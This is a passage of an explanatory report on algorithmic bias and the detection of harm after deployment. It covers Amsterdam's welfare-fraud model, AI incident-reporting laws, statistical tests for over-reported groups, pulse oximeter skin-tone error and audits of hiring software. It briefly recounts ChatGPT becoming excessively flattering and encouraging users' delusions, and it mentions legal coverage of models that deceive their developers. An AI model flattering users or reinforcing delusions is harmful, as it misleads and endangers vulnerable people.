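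The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

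| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was much more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Yet its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. Both can be true because, in the data, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were marked as needing investigation, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. When these shares differ, making one measure equal between groups usually leaves another unequal. The shares also depend on officials' judgments, which may have been biased.

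Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

### The correction and the pilot

The city corrected the model by giving more weight in its training data to Western applicants who had needed investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. For example, if 20 of 50 Western applicants and 30 of 50 non-Western applicants needed investigation, counting each of the 20 as 1.25 cases and each of the 30 as 0.83 gives both groups a total of about 25. Among applicants who did not need investigation, the weights are swapped, so those totals match too. The model is then less likely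 to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs that someone needs investigation.

On the old applications, this nearly eliminated the gap by nationality, and the city's internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

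In mid-2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The table shows which applicants were wrongly flagged more often at each stage.

| | By nationality | By sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers, before the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, old applications | About equal | Men |
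| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold could have fixed the overflagging, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

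Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%), a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike.

Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other applicants to be flagged, and the correction, which reweighted by nationality, widened that gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

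### Why the city stopped

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. But in November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. Doubt about the model counted against continuing in Amsterdam, whereas at OpenAI the testers' doubts could stop a launch only if they outweighed the good numbers.

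Amsterdam also had an easier choice. Its pilot showed little benefit, so the city lost little by stopping, whereas users in OpenAI's trial preferred the update. Amsterdam might have decided differently if Smart Check had found far more incorrect applications than the caseworkers did.

Public bodies sometimes go ahead with a system despite a written warning. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers piloted GeoMatch, an algorithm for placing refugees around the country, although one report had warned of a high risk of ethnic discrimination, according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*.

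Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022, long before the city stopped the project, the council called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city gave the council no power to block the pilot.

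Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the problem could not be fixed. He argued that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, and that a correction for migrant women might miss those in certain neighbourhoods. He also objected in principle to judging people by what others had done before them. Hilde Weerts, who researches fairness in AI, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened, and that preventing it means dealing with its deeper causes.

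The defenders' best argument is that stopping Smart Check meant going back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, makes this point, and Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why an algorithm should have to meet a higher standard than caseworkers do. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

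## How harm is noticed and reported after release

Amsterdam found the bias in Smart Check because the city looked for it. When a fault gets through testing into a widely used system, someone outside the developer's team often has to notice the harm first. That person may file an incident report, a record that a deployed system caused or nearly caused harm. But most users of AI systems have no obvious place to send one, and many people who are harmed never tell anyone.

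### From a harmed person to public knowledge

People who report harm usually start by complaining to the company. If the company does nothing, a journalist or researcher may take up the case, a lawyer may sue, and a regulator may eventually investigate, but cases drop out at each step.

Many people never complain because they don't know that a system harmed them. Hospitals do not tell patients that software ranked them too low for extra care. Someone with a grandiose delusion may be grateful to the chatbot that encourages it. A lonely teenager may hide his conversations. If he dies, his parents can connect the death to a chatbot only by getting into his phone or account. The company may not notice either, because it can't distinguish a user who has died from one who has stopped logging in.

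Journalists tend to choose striking cases, and researchers choose systems they can get data on. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with a serious injury, evidence that the system contributed to it and a lawyer willing to take the case. A woman whose speech recogniser gets one word in five wrong has lost too little to sue over. Even a strong case may end in a settlement before the company's internal documents are disclosed in court.

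Regulators tend to act late. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI's maker and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order came 19 months after Sewell Setzer's death and 11 months after his mother sued.

These losses multiply, so small differences between groups become large ones. Suppose the path has four steps, and at each step 30% of the cases from one group go forward but only 20% of the cases from another, perhaps because its members have less money or speak less English. Of 1,000 harmed people in each group, about 8 from the first and fewer than 2 from the second will reach the end (0.3⁴ = 0.81% and 0.2⁴ = 0.16%). The public will hear of roughly five times as many cases from the first group, although both groups were harmed equally.

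### What companies learn from complaints

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at ten companies and a survey of another 267. Interviewees often said that their teams discovered serious fairness problems only when customers complained or the press reported them. "You'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online," said an image classification engineer. In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some existed.

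Complaints did not always lead to a fix. Customers of one image captioning product complained that it recognised celebrities from some countries but kept misidentifying famous people from others. Nobody on the team knew what the misidentified celebrities looked like, so they struggled to choose photographs that would fix the problem. Teams also had trouble telling an isolated mistake from a pattern. A manager of a translation product said it would be much easier to persuade colleagues if someone could produce a hundred examples of the same failure.

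The study probably overstates how often teams learn of problems from the press, because the researchers sought out teams whose products had already been in the news for bias. It also predates ChatGPT, and companies that run chatbots can now search millions of conversations for signs of problems, though they still have to know what to search for.

More recent events suggest that the form of a complaint affects how quickly a company responds. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of complaints about ChatGPT from spring 2025. When an April update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, users of X posted funny or alarming examples, and thousands of likes and reposts showed that others had the same problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed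 spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National publications covered these accounts, but mostly as individual stories. OpenAI published its first test results on psychosis and mania that October.

Dai and her co-authors speculate that X worked as a crude way of counting complaints and Reddit did not. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that OpenAI could fix the flattery by going back to an older model, whereas delusions that build up over weeks are harder to fix. A failure that affects few people and looks dull in a screenshot has neither a rough count of complaints on X nor an easy fix.

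Some warning signs were public much earlier. In another study, Dai and colleagues found that descriptions of using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially on Reddit's ChatGPT forum after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have detected the change almost as it happened. The posts can't show how many people used ChatGPT in this way, or whether the new model caused the increase.

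### Who has to report what

Reporting systems could catch some of the cases that this informal process misses. The AI Incident Database, a public website launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone about any AI system. It makes past failures easy to look up, but its entries typically come from the news, so it leaves out most failures that the press doesn't cover.

American rules on medical devices are much stricter. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, and the reporting form has fields for the patient's age and sex.

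Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated cars. A crash may have to be reported if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the damage or injury is serious enough, whether or not the software was to blame. The reports record whether the car hit a pedestrian or a cyclist, but have no field for the person's age, sex or skin tone. They therefore would not directly show whether these cars hit children more often than adults.

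Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns.

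The AI Act's duty to report, in Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has almost nothing to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems and their obligations start. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. Even then, they will cover many older systems only if someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Commission also has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after release.

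Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these providers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also covers deaths and injuries caused by a stolen model or by a developer's loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

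The table compares these systems and applies each to the death by suicide of one teenager after months of chatbot use.

| | Who must report | Deadline | Is the victim's group recorded? | Would this death count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody, but anyone may | None | Sometimes, in the description | Yes, if someone submits it |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | 30 days for manufacturers, 5 working days if urgent | Age and sex | Only if the chatbot is a medical device |
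| US crash reports | Makers and operators of automated cars | 5 days for serious crashes (2025 rules) | Type of road user only | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 after a death | No requirement | No, for most chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No requirement | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No requirement | No |

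Only the voluntary reporting system clearly covers the death. The FDA's rules would apply to a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but not to a general assistant or a companion chatbot. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither of these. SB 53 deals with much larger disasters.

Article 55 comes closest, but it leaves much to the company's judgment. A provider has to conclude that its model may have led to the death, and the causes of a suicide are hard to establish. OpenAI disputes what caused Adam Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may see nothing to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. If a small company builds a companion app on someone else's model, the model's provider may never hear of a death. Other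 kinds of harm may also fall outside the Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The crash rules avoid this difficulty because they require a company to report what happened without deciding why. The FDA's standard, "may have caused or contributed to", also requires less than proof.

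Another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. They will not have to report deaths or users' ages, so a rise in referrals could mean that more users were in crisis or that the chatbot had become better at recognising a crisis.

Reporting duties built around incidents are also poorly suited to some harms. When hospital software ranks a sick patient too low, no one would call it an incident, and the injustice appears only when thousands of patients are compared. Article 73 could in principle cover such a case as a breach of fundamental rights, but only after someone had made that comparison. Raman and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives priority to serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased outputs.

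### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of reports does not show which group is most at risk. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but file 40% of the reports of harm. Their share of reports is four times their share of users. In general,

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting rate.

The relative risk is how often members of the group suffer harm, compared with the average user. The relative reporting rate is the number of reports per harmed person in the group, compared with the same figure for all users. A ratio of 4 could come from either factor, or from both. The table shows three possibilities for a chatbot with a million users, of whom 1,000 suffer harm.

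| | Teenagers report more | Some of each | Teenagers suffer more harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed teenagers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Harmed adults | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| Harmed teenagers who report | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Harmed adults who report | 6.7% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Reports from teenagers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Reports from adults | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Relative risk for teenagers | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative reporting rate for teenagers | 4 | 2 | 1 |

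Someone who has only the 100 reports cannot tell these situations apart. Harm to teenagers might be reported more often because parents report it for them, or less often because teenagers are ashamed. If teenagers were four times as likely to be harmed but only a quarter as likely to report it, the ratio would be 1 and the reports would not show the higher risk.

The share of users is often uncertain too. A 13-year-old who gives a false date of birth counts as an adult user, but a parent who reports the harm will give the child's real age. If teenagers in the example were really 20% of users, the ratio would be 2, not 4. The FDA warns that its device reports alone cannot show how often an event occurs, partly because they do not include how often people use each device. Crash reports have the same weakness unless someone adds the miles driven.

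A count of deaths among chatbot users must also be compared with the number that would have happened anyway. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and at that rate about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year if chatbots had no effect. A list of users who died therefore can't show whether a chatbot raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. For an individual death, the best evidence of a chatbot's effect is usually in the person's conversations with it.

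### Collecting reports to find a pattern

In their 2026 paper, Dai and colleagues propose a system that would analyse reports together instead of handling each one separately. They call it aggregated individual reporting, and they knew of no public version in mainstream use for AI. It would work as follows:

1. An organisation chooses one AI system to monitor and defines the people it affects. The organisation can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency.
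2. Anyone in that population can report a bad experience with the system. The form might ask for a transcript, the person's age and a description of what went wrong.
3. The organisation combines the reports as they arrive and looks for groups or kinds of failure that come up unusually often.
4. When a pattern passes a limit, the organisation acts. A developer might withdraw an update, a hospital might change its instructions to staff, and a charity might go to the press or to court.

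For example, a hospital could collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up their appointments. One wrong prescription might be an isolated error, but 30 similar reports could show that the software makes mistakes with drugs that patients must take on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and ask the manufacturer to fix the software.

Collecting complaints is not enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and her co-authors know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing them together. By contrast, when the Mozilla Foundation combined volunteers' reports about YouTube videos they regretted watching, it found that people who did not speak English were the worst affected, which no volunteer could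 have discovered alone. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether the study led it to change its recommendations.

### A test for over-represented groups

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to flag a group that files too many reports for its size. For each group, they test whether its share of reports is more than β times its share of users. Setting β above 1 allows for some difference in reporting. If members of the group file at most b times as many reports per harmed person as the average, a flag implies that

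relative risk ≥ β / b.

For instance, if teenagers' share of reports is at least three times their share of users, and harmed teenagers file at most 1.5 times as many reports each as the average harmed user, then teenagers' risk of harm is at least twice the average.

The organisation will want to check after every report, which gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. One of the tests deals with this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1, and every new report multiplies the stake by

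1 + λ × (x − β × the group's share of users).

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet, and the test adjusts it as reports arrive.

Suppose teenagers are 10% of users, β is 2, and λ stays at 1. A report from a teenager multiplies the stake by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If teenagers file exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. With fair bets, a stake that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching 290. An organisation that tracks 29 groups and flags any whose stake reaches 290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If teenagers file 40% of reports, their stake will typically reach 290 after about 56 reports in total.

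### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried this test and two others on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and β. They would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

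In these tests, the researchers had some benefit of hindsight because they already knew to look for myocarditis. An official in early 2021 would have needed a hint from doctors' case reports. Even without the vaccine, myocarditis is more common in young men than in other people, so a high share of reports does not prove that the vaccine is the cause.

The second trial used real mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated reports. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. The researchers knew which of 115 groups, defined by age, sex and race, had suffered this most, so they could check the flags. With β at 1.2, the betting test flagged its first group after an average of about 400 to 640 reports. That group's true risk was about 1.7 times the average. With β at 1.8, it took between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

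The results also depended on who reported. In one simulation, applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, although lenders often had good reason to refuse them. With β at 1.6, a faster but less cautious test flagged groups whose average risk was only 5% above normal. Under the same conditions, the betting test did much better, flagging groups whose average risk was 71% above normal, but it needed about six times as many reports.

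### Where the method struggles

The method replaces the missing reporting rate with an explicit assumption, b, which cannot be verified from the reports. In the mortgage simulation, when every refused applicant complained, one group filed 2.3 times as many reports per harmed person as the average. To estimate b, the organisation would need other evidence, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they were harmed and whether they reported it.

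The betting test also takes much longer to flag small groups. A group that makes up 1% of users and 4% of reports has the same ratio of 4 as the teenagers in the example, but the test would typically need about 715 reports to flag it, instead of 56. Very rare harms are even harder to detect, since the test would need ten deaths to raise the alarm even if every reported death were a teenager's. That is too many to wait for, so each death needs its own investigation, like the one that followed the Uber crash.

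An organised campaign could also flood a public reporting system with false reports, as angry customers sometimes do with online reviews. Other people will not report harm because the form is too long or they have never heard of it. A child in crisis is unlikely to fill in a form, so relatives, teachers and doctors need to be able to report as well.

A developer that collects reports of harm has the best data and can repair the system, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside group doesn't have this conflict of interest, but it often depends on temporary funding and has to guess how many people in each group use the product. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that commentators had praised but that no longer exists.

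### The failures that never become public

Public records also leave out nearly all the failures that developers catch before release. A company that finds a dangerous fault in testing usually repairs it without reporting it publicly. If the fault had reached users and someone had died, there might have been newspaper articles, a lawsuit and an entry in the AI Incident Database.

Suppose developers find 1,000 serious faults, 900 of them before release and 100 only after someone is harmed. The public learns of 3 from the first group and 40 from the second. Anyone who counts only the public cases will conclude that 93% of serious faults are found only after harm (40 / 43), when the true figure is 10%. The public record could look the same if the true figure were 80%. Both figures leave out faults that harm people without anyone noticing.

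Incident records show that some faults are found only after a tragedy, and they can show in detail how testing missed them, but they can't show what share of faults are found this way or whether that share is falling. The survey by Holstein and colleagues comes closer because it asked people inside companies, but it measured how many practitioners recognised the problem, not how many faults testing missed. To calculate the share, a researcher would need a developer's full list of serious faults, including when and how the developer found each one. Much of that information is probably in the developer's test logs and bug reports, which outsiders rarely see.

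## What happened where testing by group was required or expected

Regulators sometimes require or expect developers to test by group. The longest record of how this works in practice is for pulse oximeters, which contain no AI. The FDA has asked manufacturers for years to include dark-skinned people in their tests, but the devices still overestimate blood oxygen in many people with dark skin.

### How skin affects an oxygen reading

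A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the share of the haemoglobin in a person's blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through a finger. Blood that is short of oxygen absorbs more of the red light. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so part of the light signal rises and falls with the pulse, while skin and bone absorb a steady amount. The device calculates

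R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R to a saturation using measurements from volunteers. A common approximation is

saturation ≈ 110 − 25R.

The device divides by the steady signal to cancel out the effect of skin colour, but this works imperfectly. In experiments on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment makes the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. At a true saturation of 80%, R should be 1.2. If pigment reduces it to 1.1, the device shows 82.5%, making the patient look healthier than he is.

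### From the first warnings to the 2020 study

Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters overestimated blood oxygen in healthy dark-skinned volunteers, and later found the error was largest at saturations below 80%, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*. Few people outside the field noticed until the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors relied on oximeters to decide who needed oxygen or a hospital bed.

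In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken at almost the same time. They used records of 276 Black and 1,333 white patients at the University of Michigan, and a second set of 1,050 Black and 7,342 white patients from several hospitals (Physician's Weekly, 2021). They looked at readings of 92 to 96%, which usually reassure a doctor, and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. In Michigan this happened in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from white patients. In the second set the figures were 17% and 6% (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020).

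The study used recorded race instead of skin colour. It also pooled devices from several manufacturers, so it could not show which ones were at fault. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided both problems. They tested five oximeter models that England's health service had given Covid patients to use at home. They tested them on 903 intensive care patients and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. Readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for darker skin than for lighter.

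That small difference had large effects. Patients at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. When the true saturation was 92% or less, the device showed more than 94% in 1 to 27% of measurements for lighter skin and 8 to 62% for darker skin, depending on the device model. False alarms were more common for patients with lighter skin.

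As in face recognition, applying one threshold to everyone turns a small shift in scores into a large gap in errors. Suppose two patients both have a true saturation of 91%, and their readings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, centred on 92% for the lighter-skinned patient and 93% for the darker-skinned one. The lighter-skinned patient will get a reading above 94% about 9% of the time, and the darker-skinned patient about 25%.

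Not every study finds the gap. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found no clear evidence of bias by skin tone in three oximeters, but its estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small effect. Two of the three also failed to meet the FDA's 2013 criteria for overall accuracy. A review of the wider literature, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients, but found too little evidence to conclude firmly how much this harms Black patients' health.

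### Why the old test let the error through

The FDA's 2013 guidance and the 2017 international standard both called for testing pulse oximeters on people with dark skin, but on very few of them. The standard required at least ten volunteers, including two with "darkly pigmented" skin, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. Two people cannot represent everyone with dark skin, and manufacturers had no agreed way to decide whose skin counted as dark.

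Adding volunteers would not have been enough, because the pass mark applied to everyone's results combined. The measure is the root mean square error, which squares each difference between the device's reading and the blood test, averages the squares and takes the square root. Suppose the error is 1.5 points for eight lighter-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two darker-skinned ones, with equal numbers of readings from each person. The combined error is

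√(0.8 × 1.5² + 0.2 × 5²) ≈ 2.6 points.

The 2013 guidance set a limit of 3 points for ordinary finger clips, so this device would pass. A manufacturer could meet the requirement to include dark-skinned people without showing that the device worked for them.

### The FDA's 2025 draft

In January 2025 the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* proposed a much stricter test. The manufacturer would recruit at least 150 healthy adults, lower their blood oxygen under controlled conditions and compare at least 3,000 oximeter readings with blood samples. Staff would match each volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin tones. At least a quarter of the volunteers would come from each of three groups: tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10.

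Because people can disagree about a colour chart, the manufacturer would also measure skin tone with an instrument. It records lightness, L, and yellowness, b, from which the manufacturer calculates an angle:

angle = arctan[(L − 50) / b].

Darker skin has a lower angle. A lightness of 35 and a yellowness of 12, for example, give an angle of −51°. At least half the volunteers in the darkest group would need an angle of −50° or below, so a manufacturer could not fill that group with people who only just qualify.

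The draft keeps a limit on overall error and adds limits on differences by skin tone. The average error in any two of the three groups would have to differ by less than 3.5 percentage points at true saturations of 70 to 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above 85%. The same limits would apply to the difference in error across 100 degrees of measured skin tone.

The manufacturer would also have to show with statistical confidence that the device met the limits. If the measured difference is 1 point with a margin of error of 0.4, the true difference is probably below 1.5 and the device passes. If the margin is 0.8, the true difference could be above 1.5 and the device fails. A small sample widens the margin and makes the device more likely to fail, which gives the manufacturer a reason to recruit enough people.

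The limit of 1.5 points may still be too loose. In Martin and colleagues' study, average differences were no more than 1.5 points, yet low oxygen was missed 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with darker skin. The comparison is rough because those patients were critically ill and the FDA's volunteers would be healthy. But a limit on missed cases would address the danger more directly than a limit on average error.

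### The draft's status, and what manufacturers have done meanwhile

When the FDA issued the draft, it expected to finish the guidance later in 2025, according to Van Alstin's *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*. Instead, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction". In October 2026 the agency moved it up to its second tier of priorities for the coming year, which it will publish if resources permit, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). If the FDA meets that goal, it will publish the final version by September 2027, some 22 years after Bickler's first report. Until then the 2013 guidance remains in place. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its device is safe.

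ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the international standard, was published in April, before the FDA had finished its own rules. It requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin tones, lowers the permitted overall error and requires manufacturers to determine how the error differs by skin tone. In June, Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared a new oximeter that the company had tested on people across the full range of skin tones. Medtronic cited the new standard and growing attention from regulators, so the prospect of stricter rules may already have influenced manufacturers. Its announcement gave no error rates by skin tone.

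### AI medical devices

The FDA had listed 903 AI-enabled devices by the end of August 2024, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. Many analyze X-rays or other scans. The agency usually publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears.

These summaries often don't even describe the patients in the test. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices from 2024 and found data on patients' sex in 43.5% of the summaries and on race or ethnicity in 15.5%. A summary that does describe the patients may still not show how well the device worked for each group.

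The 2026 review *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* checked 545 studies of radiology AI products for actual results by group. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 83 gave the product's performance for any such group. Six of the 83 didn't say how many patients were in the group, so a reader can't tell whether a gap in performance is real or due to chance. The other 77 studies, 14% of the total, covered 52 products. A study counted even if it compared only men with women, so fewer than 14% can have reported results by race.

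*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of the 20 products reported results by scanner brand. One program for finding lung nodules caught 65% of them on one company's machines and 69% on another's. Manufacturers can therefore publish separate results when they consider the comparison relevant.

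### Why so few devices report results by group

Part of the explanation is that most manufacturers of AI devices can sell a new device in the United States after showing only that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA can accept this without a new clinical study. If nobody tested the older device by group, equivalence is little evidence of how well the new one works for each group.

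The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means it recommends something but does not require it. A manufacturer may send the agency results by group and leave them out of the public summary, so published figures understate how much testing takes place. Some manufacturers cannot calculate results by race because the scans they bought or borrowed came without that information.

Reporting on the diversity of test participants may be improving. AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a research letter that found "low but improving uptake" of such reporting in FDA clearance documents. In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance for AI devices that includes advice on bias and transparency, according to Medical Device Developments' *FDA issues draft guidance for AI based device development*. Finishing that draft is one of the agency's top priorities for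 the year to September 2027, ahead of the oximeter guidance.

Weak testing before release may lead to recalls. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale reported in 2025 that 60 of 950 authorised AI medical devices had been recalled, and that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalls involved devices without clinical validation, meaning a test on real patients or their data. The study does not prove that such a test would have prevented the recalls, and it did not measure harm by group.

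### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City chose to make results public and let job applicants and employers respond to them. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants that it uses the software.

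The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose a program screens 740 applications and passes some of them on to a recruiter.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 80 | 36 | 45% | 0.90 |
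| Black women | 60 | 21 | 35% | 0.70 |

American employment lawyers often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 warrants further examination. The ratio is 0.87 for women as a whole and 0.84 for Black applicants as a whole. Only the intersectional group falls below 0.8, and Local Law 144 requires auditors to report such groups. In this respect, the law is stricter than the FDA's draft on oximeters, which sets no limits for combinations of skin tone and sex.

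However, the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability, and an auditor may leave out of the calculation any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor may also exclude some historical data, such as certain time periods, as long as the report discloses this. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run a company that sells software for these audits, identify further problems with the ratios and the reliability of the data.

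An impact ratio also does not measure whether the program chose the right people. A program that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. Oximeter testers can compare each reading with a blood test, but a hiring auditor has no equivalent measure of who would have done the job well.

### Few employers published anything

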